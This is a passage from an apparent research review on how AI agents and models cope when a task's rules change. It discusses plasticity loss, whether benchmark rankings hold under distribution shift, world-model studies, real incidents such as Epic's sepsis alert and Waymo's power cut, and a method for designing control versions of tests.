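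| Harness | Correct overall | Answered right after triggering the change | Correct when it activated the machine again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 50 | 7 | 22 of 30 |
| Plan | 34 of 50 | 14 | 31 of 33 |
| Plan and monitor | 45 of 50 | 3 | 41 of 43 |

The plan made the agent much better at finding the new rule, but it also led the agent to trigger the change more often and then answer too early, so the overall scores make the plan look useless. The monitor mostly fixed these problems. However, its designers had anticipated a rule change and built it to look for one, so its success is little evidence of whether the agent could have thought of the possibility by itself.

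Alderete and colleagues describe the early answers as coming before any evidence of the new rule, but some may have come after it. They sorted episodes by the number of activations, so an agent that saw A and B fail after the change but never got the machine to light up again would be in the same group. The monitor's success suggests that this happened, because it could hardly have detected a broken rule before the agent had seen a failure. They also report that no agent in the last column gave the old answer. This is less impressive than it sounds because all of those agents had already seen the machine light up with C, D and E on it.

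The same harnesses didn't help when the machine was unreliable. All three versions scored between 73% and 77% when the right objects lit it up only 70% of the time. A monitor flagged randomness in 77% of episodes, but the agent still couldn't tell a useless object from a useful one that had failed by chance.

### Seeing a failure and finding its cause

In real work, a failed rule usually has several parts, and only some of them may have changed. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated decisions in areas such as finance and healthcare. Each model chose between weaker and stronger interventions under a hidden rule, and could test invented cases to find out which factors mattered. Partway through, one factor stopped mattering, another took its place, and the effect of a third reversed.

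The score is zero for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. Six of the models had learned enough before the change that their scores could fall, and those scores dropped by 26.9 points on average immediately after it. By the end, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Some of that shortfall may have causes other than the rule change, because GPT-6 Sol's overall score was nearly the same in a version where the rule never changed.

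The models' descriptions of the rule are more direct evidence. In 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, a model described the same rule before and after the change. Models recognised a replaced factor more reliably than a reversed one. In 17.7% of episodes they found both parts of the replacement but missed the reversal, while in only 4.1% they found the reversal but not both parts of the replacement. A model can still believe that a factor matters after its effect reverses, which may make the error harder to notice. But a model also had to get the direction right twice to score on a reversal, so habit may not explain the whole difference.

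A model can detect a change by repeating an old test and checking whether the result is the same. Models that repeated more old tests per episode tended to identify the change better. GPT-6 Luna repeated less than one per episode on average, and it gave the same rule before and after the change in 65.6% of its episodes. But when Wang and colleagues forced the models to run more tests, average performance didn't improve, probably because the extra tests weren't the informative ones. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show the best that models could do in late 2026.

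Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, looked more closely at what happens between a failure and a new plan. They took command-line tasks that an agent had solved and changed something its solution depended on, for example by making a folder read-only. The goal stayed the same and a solution still existed. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised that something had changed about equally often:

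| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

A language model assigned these stages, so the exact figures depend on its judgement. The weaker agents also repeated failed approaches more often. When the instructions disclosed the change, the seven models tested recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost performance. This suggests that most of the loss came from having to work out what was wrong rather than from the new task being harder.

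Training on changed tasks helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, solve them more often. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones, so it still solved changed tasks only about a fifth as often as unchanged ones. When half of the training tasks contained a change, it solved 56.2% of unchanged tasks and 27.6% of changed ones, or about half as many. You would expect this from the chest experiments, because ordinary tasks offer few chances for a revised strategy to earn a reward.

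All of these changes cause failures. But if the old method still works and is just no longer the best, an agent will find out only by trying something else. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports that, across repeated attempts at unfamiliar games, people tried more varied strategies than agents, which more often reused strategies that had worked.

### When a stored lesson misleads

Some agents save lessons from earlier tasks, which gives them another source of outdated or misplaced rules. Suppose an agent searching a database for everyone aged at least 18 writes `age > 18`, which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The correction is `age >= 18`. If the agent remembers this as "use `>=` for age limits", it will wrongly include 18-year-olds when someone next asks for people strictly above 18.

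*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a memory system designed to avoid this. After a failure, the system tries small edits from the same starting point and saves an edit only if a test shows an improvement. Each saved edit comes with a condition for using it, such as "the request includes the boundary value". The instructions for writing these conditions require that each one could be false for a similar-looking task. A separate component decides whether to use a saved edit or ignore the memory.

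The researchers compared COUNTERMEM with ReasoningBank, which stores more general strategies, on look-alike tasks where the old correction was wrong. COUNTERMEM solved 49.8% of them and ReasoningBank 36.4%. When COUNTERMEM used a stored lesson, it did harm 11.8% of the time, compared with 27.6% for ReasoningBank. Without the conditions, COUNTERMEM's harm rate rose to 34.2%, so a tested correction with no stated limits was at least as risky as an untested strategy.

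The comparison favours COUNTERMEM, because the researchers generated the look-alike tasks by making its stored conditions false. Real look-alikes may differ in ways those conditions don't cover. The tasks also test something narrower than a change in the rules, because the lesson about `>=` is still right for "at least", much as the accountants' routine rule was still right for most of their clients. The memory stayed fixed during testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system could retire a lesson that had become wrong everywhere. Pu and colleagues list this as future work.

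### Retraining and loss of plasticity

A system can also adapt by retraining, but earlier training can make it learn new tasks more slowly. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in image recognition. A network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks didn't get harder on average. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early ones, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as, or worse than, a much simpler linear model.

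Another experiment had a better control. A network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and eventually 100. The task gets harder as kinds are added, so at each stage the researchers compared the network with a new one trained from scratch on the same objects. Earlier training helped at first but hurt after 40 kinds, and by 100 the old network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's.

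They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO, one of the algorithms from the Atari tests, did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Habits learned on the earlier floors can't be the whole explanation, because when the friction never changed, the robot's performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps.

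In these networks, many units had become almost inactive and the weights had grown. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the problem with a method they call continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. Keeping the weights small also helped in many cases.

### Language models that have trained for too long

Language models can also lose plasticity, although the measured effects are much smaller. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeatedly cycled models of 5 million to 314 million parameters through eight languages, training on one at a time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell.

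The smallest models got slower at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. Larger ones first got faster, since knowing other languages helped, and later slowed down. The changes were small, with the largest model improving by a little over 1.5% before the trend turned. The turning point is where further training stops helping, so a model just past it may still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after one cycle.

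The researchers estimate that the turning point comes after $T$ blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of parameters outside the model's vocabulary table:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}.$$

A model ten times larger can train for about 6.7 times longer before the trend reverses. The formula gives a turning point of about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the largest model tested, which had 314 million parameters. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so here too the loss didn't require changes in the data.

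Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They took versions saved at different points in its original training and taught each to follow instructions. Before this extra training, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse. This small reversal didn't appear in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

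Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more fragile, which is nearly the opposite of making it resist change. The longer a model had trained, the more a change of a given size damaged its existing abilities, even when the change was just random noise added to its weights. Smaller adjustments do less damage, but they limit how much the model can learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, and OLMo-1B did get worse at the new task. But part of the damage was to older abilities, which is closer to forgetting.

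A model's ability to adapt depends on how it was trained as well as for how long. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. Models trained with more weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that such models can make slightly worse predictions before fine-tuning, so a developer who chooses the setting by those predictions alone could end up with a less adaptable model.

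### How far the likeness to human entrenchment goes

The resemblance holds in one respect, because earlier training left both the people and the network worse off than beginners. After the letter swap, people needed more than twice as much practice as they had the first time, and the network that had learned its 100 kinds of object a few at a time did worse than one that started fresh.

The people in the letter searches were still distracted by their old targets, but they had no unusual trouble with other searches. By contrast, a network that has lost plasticity is worse at learning even things unrelated to its old tasks, such as Vietnamese. OLMo-1B became easier to damage, rather than more fixed in what it had learned.

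Dane expected new situations to keep experts flexible, but the image network lost plasticity even though every task it trained on was new. Variety did help Qwen3-8B, whose training tasks included changes it had to recover from. But that training taught it a skill, and doesn't show that its network became better at learning in general.

Loss of plasticity also can't explain why an agent sticks to an old rule in the middle of a task if its weights are fixed, as they were in the tests with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.20. The small model that almost never tried the hammer is a closer match to entrenchment. Longer training runs showed that it could still learn to switch, but the key worked so often that the model rarely tried anything else.

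## What familiar benchmark scores predict

An ordinary benchmark score can be a poor guide to how far a system's performance will drop when a task's structure changes, and to which system will then perform best. Someone choosing between two systems mainly needs the ranking to hold, while a person who already depends on one needs to know how far its score will fall.

In games and programming, familiar benchmark scores have sometimes failed to predict how systems perform when the task changes. PPO outscored people on 12 of 15 Atari games but on only two of the altered versions. Two coding agents that scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified were 65 points apart in Brainfuck. But researchers chose those tasks because they expected systems to struggle with them, and larger studies of everyday changes have found more mixed results.

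### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that model rankings hold when the images change comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on images like those it had trained on and on different ones. The different images included satellite photos from later years, wildlife photos from cameras in new places, and ordinary photos with artificial fog.

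Accuracy usually fell, but the models that did best on the familiar images also did best on the new ones. On a graph of new accuracy against old accuracy, the models lay close to a line. R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.94 or higher for most of the changes. Among the changes with a clear trend, the fit was weakest for the wildlife photos, with an R² of 0.88 for models that had first trained on another large image collection and 0.54 for models that hadn't.

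The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + c.$$

Suppose $m$ is 1 and $c$ is −0.5. Three models would then score as follows:

| Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
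|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| 98% | 94% | 4 points |

All three models score lower, but their ranking stays the same and the best model loses the fewest points. In the bridge experiment, by contrast, the experts had more trouble with the deep changes than the novices did.

Miller and colleagues found that it made little difference how a model reached its score. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar ones, lay on the same line as deep networks. So did models trained for less time or on as little as 1% of the data.

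Nearly all of these are surface changes that leave the right answer the same, as when a truck appears in fog. The line is therefore good evidence about unfamiliar appearances, but it isn't evidence about what happens when the right answer changes.

Familiar scores failed to predict new ones even under some surface changes. In one task, models looked for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images and that stained and imaged its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on those from the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

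### When the relation between input and answer changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied changes in P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input. They used tables of census and traffic data for tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained 22 kinds of algorithm on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another, using 200 settings for each.

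They also estimated how much of each drop came from a change in P(Y|X) and how much from a different mix of inputs, by comparing the two places on the kinds of people or journeys found in both. The percentages in the third column are for one well-tuned algorithm, XGBoost.

| Task and change | Drop in accuracy | Share of drop due to P(Y|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |
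| Public health insurance: 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi journeys: New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance: Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house: Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income: California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Traffic accidents: California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |

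The size of the drop in accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the ranking would hold. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points when the age mix changed, but the old scores still predicted the new ones well. Between Mississippi and Hawaii, accuracy fell by only 8.3 points, but the old scores were much less predictive.

R² was highest in the two rows where P(Y|X) accounted for the smallest share of the drop. The other five rows show no clear relation. P(Y|X) accounted for all of the taxi drop and 60% of the traffic accident drop, yet R² was higher for taxis. A low R² means that the old score was little help in picking the best model for the new place, not that the ranking reversed. R² can be low simply because the models had similar scores to begin with.

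The Puerto Rico result also shows that a change can look structural because the system lacks information. When Liu and colleagues added a census variable for how well each person spoke English, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in California hardly changed (81.7% before and 81.8% after), so a developer who tested only there would have seen no reason to include the variable.

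Changes in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcomes, seem to be common in this kind of data. They were the main cause in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of places or periods between which performance dropped by more than 8 points (the paper also gives 87%). But the data are all tables about people and traffic, and such changes are rarer in image recognition.

### Shortcuts that still work

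Researchers' choice of which changes to test may also make the line look more reassuring than it should. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to spot collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, so the model could do well by looking for the tube. It would then miss untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

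Suppose researchers test this model at a second hospital where the patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes. The images look different, but the shortcut still works, so a model that relies on the tube will do well at both hospitals, and the scores will rise together. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks of this kind have the same flaw. They derive the conditions under which a change can reveal reliance on a shortcut, and show that under those conditions the strong positive relation between old and new scores should disappear.

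A strong relation between models' scores on familiar benchmarks and their scores on another test suggests that the test doesn't penalize shortcuts. A weak relation doesn't prove that it does, because unreliable scores or models of nearly equal ability would also weaken the relation.

An average can hide the problem too. Imagine a test of 100 images, 60 in which a shortcut works and 40 in which it fails:

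| Model | Familiar test | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | All 100 new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 57 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 67% |
| B | 80% | 45 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 63% |

Model A wins both tests overall but does much worse on the 40 images that matter most for judging robustness. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for similar groups of images. They found groups of new images on which models that were more accurate on familiar images did worse, and some of these groups contained more than half of the new images. Because the method looks for such groups, it could find some by chance. The result is most convincing where the images in a group share a recognisable feature, as the researchers report theirs do.

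Sometimes the relation reverses for a whole test. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in real data, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a reversal on purpose with coloured handwritten digits. Colour was a clue to the right answer in training and a weaker clue in the test. Models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the test when the training labels contained few mistakes, but did worse when the labels contained many. The normal relation returned when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorised the wrong labels, so the reversal depended on how the models had trained as well as on the change in the colour clue.

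### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can also get an almost perfect score because the test is too easy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the models learned to predict the next direction without ever seeing a map.

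The researchers trained separate models on three kinds of route between intersections: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. All three models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. Between 96% and 99% of the whole routes they planned were valid, and the model trained on unaltered shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

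Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, there was a fixed chance that the software would replace the model's choice with a random legal turn, after which the model had to carry on from the new position. A legal way to the destination always remained. The table shows how often the whole route was valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
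|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A single detour was probably enough to make the shortest-path model fail, at least usually. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 32% of similar routes would include at least one, which is almost exactly the share that failed.

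The familiar scores did not predict this difference, because the model that coped best and the model that coped badly both started at 99%. The model that coped best was trained on random walks, which wander, so it would have given less direct routes under normal conditions. But its training had covered many places that a shortest path would never pass through, which prepared it much better for being forced off its route.

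The detours weren't a structural change, since the streets, the destination and the legal turns all stayed the same. Like the unusual chess boards, they put the model in unfamiliar situations without changing the rules. But if the model couldn't recover from a wrong turn on the old map, it would be very unlikely to adapt to a new one.

### Why legal turns are a weak test

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect Four to explain the problem. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and dropping a disc into any column with space is a legal move. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the discs and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The test can't reveal this flaw until a column fills up.

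They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same series of turns are legal after both, so a model that tracks its location correctly should accept the same ones. Out of a perfect score of 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10, the traffic model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50.

The researchers also drew the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the model's own error rate, and drew a map from those. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors couldn't explain the first map.

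Language models showed a similar gap in logic puzzles about seating. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fully determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is better evidence about the test than about current systems.

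### The map inside the model

A failed test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found a faithful map of Manhattan. They could identify the current intersection from that activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

To check that the model used this information, they also edited its internal record of its position to match a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the correct final move from the new position more than half the time.

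The model's mistakes came mainly from losing track of which intersection it was at. Its internal signals for different intersections overlap, and the correct signal weakens when the model has made many moves and is still far from its destination. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but isn't at its actual location. These confusions aren't random, which could also explain why random errors didn't reproduce the strange map.

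When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a version of the detour test that forced bad turns, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, but the model still failed more than a quarter of the rides.

The defence doesn't apply to the models that had the most trouble with detours. The researchers could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the traffic model. Those models seem to have learned a much poorer map, as their performance suggested.

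Whether the hidden map matters depends on the purpose of the test. A correct map is no help to a passenger who ends up in the wrong place, but it matters to a developer, because a model that loses track of its position needs a different fix from one that never learned the streets. The low early scores in Whitespace and ARC-AGI-3 likewise understated what the models could do with a better harness.

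### How many benchmarks include a change

Most well-known benchmarks don't test how a system copes when something changes during a task. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 522 prominent benchmarks from two industry indices, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and the reports of leading AI companies. Only 45 of them (9%) were presented as including what the researchers call environmental dynamism.

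That definition is much broader than a change in the rules. It covers any relevant change during the task that the agent didn't cause, even a predictable one, so a late delivery counts. The 45 benchmarks break down like this:

| Main kind of change | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The world or system changes on its own | 27 |
| New requirements arrive during the task | 8 |
| Other players make moves | 6 |
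| New information arrives during the task | 4 |

An opponent's move in a game changes the position but not the rules. The eight benchmarks that introduce new requirements come closest to changing the goal, though some of those requirements may only add work without making the old method wrong. Only ten of the 45 benchmarks have a paper stating that the grading checked whether the agent had adapted.

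The definition is also too narrow, because it covers only changes that happen during a task. It would exclude a benchmark that gives the system ordinary chess in one task and altered chess in the next, although such a benchmark tests a structural change directly. The number of benchmarks that test changed rules could therefore be higher or lower than 45.

The counts are approximate too. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the benchmarks mostly from their papers, without looking at the tasks. When Barres and colleagues repeated the process for 40 of the benchmarks, 94% of the labels matched, but most labels were "no", so many would match by chance. If the 40 were typical and matching "no" labels counted as agreement, two unrelated sets of labels with the same share of "yes" answers would match about 86% of the time.

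Suitable tests exist outside the best-known benchmarks. In a separate group of 523 benchmarks about games or organisations, 179 were described as having a changing environment, and 37 of those introduced new requirements during the task. Barres and colleagues chose this group because they expected to find such features in it, so these counts don't show how common the features are in benchmarks generally.

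### A sepsis alert during COVID-19

Many American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alert off in April 2020 because of false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and attribute the false alarms to the pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection was now often a sign of COVID-19.

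Other hospitals also saw more alerts. Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases at 24 hospitals. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

The rise in alerts was probably partly structural, but the alert counts don't prove it. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a program that worked perfectly would have produced more alerts per patient. Severe COVID-19 can also cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. To separate these explanations, you would need to know how often patients with the same readings had sepsis before and during the pandemic.

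Epic developed the program using 2013 to 2015 records from three health systems, and reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the program rates a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. When a Michigan team tested the program on hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, it scored 0.63. Much of the gap between the advertised score and the hospital's experience therefore existed before the pandemic.

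### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. This looks like a clear example of a structural change, because a junction with dark traffic lights becomes a four-way stop, which changes what a driver should do.

But Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to the company's account of the incident. The trouble came from an extra precaution. Before crossing, cars sometimes sent a confirmation request to Waymo's remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

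Waymo said that this procedure had worked in smaller outages. Requesting help is a sensible precaution when only a few cars do it, because each gets an answer quickly, but when hundreds of junctions go dark together, the same request can leave a car blocking the road. The most important change was in the consequences of requesting help, and a test of one car at one dark junction would have missed it.

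Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. Its account doesn't include how often cars got stuck, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings. The account is also the company's own. Still, the case is poor evidence that the driving software was inflexible, since most of the difficulty seems to have come from outside the software.

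### When a familiar score is informative

A familiar score is most useful for ranking systems when the change is superficial and the systems differ widely in ability. If one image model is right 95% of the time and another 70% of the time, the first will probably still be better on foggy images. A difference of a point or two between the leaders is much less informative. The taxi models had the same familiar score but differed by 90 points on the changed task.

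A familiar benchmark score can still predict performance after a structural change if the new task needs the same underlying skill. The six coding agents ranked in almost the same order on Terminal-Bench as on the unfamiliar programming languages, probably because both required them to write scripts, run them and fix what went wrong. The score is a poor guide if systems can earn it in several ways and only some of those ways still work after the change. For example, an agent can win at Pong by tracking either the ball or the opponent, and a model can detect collapsed lungs from either the lung itself or the chest tube.

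Even when the ranking holds, the old score alone isn't enough to predict how far performance will fall. Some methods try to estimate this from a model's behaviour on new inputs, without the right answers. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared them and found that most do well with artificial damage to images but generally fail with natural changes. A pure change in P(Y|X) doesn't show in the inputs, so estimating its effect requires some of the new answers. Liu and colleagues found that even a small set of labelled examples from the new place was very useful for choosing a model.

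## How to test performance after a structural change

The most direct way to test how a system copes with a new rule is to change a rule and measure the system's performance. A low score is hard to interpret because it may come from an old habit, a harder task, confusing instructions or a missing tool. Comparing scores on several versions of the same tasks can distinguish between most of these explanations.

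### Choose the change and check that it matters

The tester should start by writing down the old rule, the new rule and an example in which the right action differs. Suppose the 5, 9 and jack of hearts are on the table, and the last player holds the king, 10 and 3. The player should play the king if the highest card wins, but if the second-highest card wins, only the 10 will take the trick, because playing the king would make the jack second-highest.

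Two changes that look alike can have very different effects. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) illustrate this with Monopoly in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. Players can build houses on a property only after buying every property of the same colour, and Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue ones. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build on it immediately because no other property is that colour, so the best strategy changes. If both turn lime green, the best strategy stays the same.

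The next step is to check that the old method fails under the new rule. In a card test with 200 problems like the one above, the tester can rescore the system's correct answers from the original game using the new rule, and none should still be right. A player that knows the new rule should be able to solve all 200; otherwise, some of the problems are impossible. Zhao and colleagues ran the old-method check on SciGame's pairs of laws, and every law failed in the other law's world.

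A test can be much weaker than it looks if nobody checks how well the old strategy works after the change. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports how a Monopoly agent did under three types of rule change, with and without the component that let it adapt. The agent won between 82% and 90% of games with the component and between 68% and 76% without it, so the old strategy still worked most of the time.

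A tester can change a task so that the old method still works but is no longer the best. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) includes a maze test in which deadly lava becomes harmless, opening a shorter path to the goal, though the agent's old route still gets there. It also includes the reverse test, in which harmless lava becomes deadly and the agent dies if it keeps taking the shorter path.

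### Build the control versions

To find out why a system fails, the tester can present each of the 200 card problems in four versions:

| Version | Pieces | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Playing cards | Highest |
| Relabelled original | Tiles with made-up names | Highest |
| New rule in unfamiliar dress | Tiles with made-up names | Second-highest |
| New rule in familiar dress | Playing cards | Second-highest |

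The original task with new names shows how much unfamiliar names lower performance when the rule is the same. The new rule with tiles shows how hard that rule is when nothing on the table looks like a playing card. If the system does worse on the new rule with cards than with tiles, the familiar appearance has probably triggered an old habit.

The versions need to match in every other way. For instance, the tile versions have to list the tiles in order, so the card versions should list the ranks in order too. The tiles also have to disguise the card game well, because a system that recognises it may apply its old habits. Several language models recognised tic-tac-toe when it was disguised as a game about adding numbers.

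An easier variant is another useful control. If every card except the highest wins, the king still loses but both the 10 and the 3 win, so a random choice is right two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. If a system does worse on this variant than on the original, the new game's difficulty can't be the reason. Blüml and colleagues used the same reasoning when they stopped the cars in Freeway.

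Some changes need fewer controls. The lowest-card rule is the original game with the ranks reversed, so the two tile versions would be the same game and the tester would need only one. But few changes outside the laboratory are this symmetrical.

### Check understanding and fix the conditions

If the system is supposed to know the new rule, the tester should check that it understands it. An easy question is enough, such as which card wins when the 5, 9, jack and king are on the table. The tester should ask it in a separate session so that it doesn't serve as practice. If the system has to discover the rule, the tester must wait until the end to ask what the rule is.

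Every version should use the same harness, with the same tools, number of attempts and limit on computation. A system that remembers the tile version may already know the new rule when it reaches the cards, so a test of first attempts should start each version with an empty memory. A separate test can keep the memory and give the system 50 ordinary card problems before the rule changes. Comparing the two would show how much harm comes from habits formed during the session rather than in training.

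Human help can also distort the result, because a person who points out the new rule halfway through has done part of the adapting for the system. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which includes a test of whether an agent could get an iPhone app through Apple's review, recommends documenting every intervention, releasing the logs, doing dry runs and reporting the cost.

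People should take the same test under conditions as close as possible to the system's. Each person should see a given problem in only one version, and the order of the versions should vary, because practice on one can help with the next. It is worth testing beginners as well as experienced players. Beginners have few habits from the game, so comparing their scores under the old and new rules gives an independent estimate of how much harder the new rule is.

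### Split a 25-point loss

Suppose a system gets these invented results on its first attempts:

| Version | Solved out of 200 | Score | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 90% | – |
| Relabelled original | 176 | 88% | 2 points |
| New rule, tiles | 150 | 75% | 13 points |
| New rule, cards | 130 | 65% | 10 points |

The rule change lowered the score by 25 points in total. The simplest way to split the loss is to attribute 2 points to surface differences, 13 to the difficulty or novelty of the new rule, and 10 to interference. A tester who had only the first and last rows might have attributed all 25 to inflexibility.

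This split assumes, among other things, that the tiles don't trigger the old habit. If they do, some of the 13 points are also due to interference. The 13 points can also include the loss of helpful experience, because a system has probably seen far more contests won by the highest than by the second-highest. Beginners have also seen more contests won by the highest, so the cleanest check would be to train new systems from scratch on each rule, which is practical only for small systems.

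The split also assumes that the 2-point surface loss applies to the last version. This is reasonable if the loss comes from something the last version shares with the tile versions, such as longer instructions. But if it comes from the made-up names, it shouldn't occur in the last version, where the names are familiar. In that case, the system would have scored about 77% with cards if its old habits hadn't interfered. Interference would then account for 12 points of the 25-point loss, and difficulty or novelty for the other 13.

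The wrong answers can also help distinguish interference from confusion. In each problem, one of the two wrong cards is the card that used to win. Suppose the system chose the old winner in 25 of its 50 failures with tiles and in 46 of its 70 failures with cards. Choices of the old winner would have risen by 21 while other mistakes fell by one, as expected from interference. If the extra failures were spread evenly between the two wrong cards, confusion would be a better explanation.

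### Allow for chance

Because each problem appears in every version, the tester can compare the versions problem by problem. Suppose the system solved 114 problems with both tiles and cards, 36 only with tiles, 16 only with cards, and 34 with neither. Let $b$ be the 36, $c$ the 16 and $n$ the 200. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

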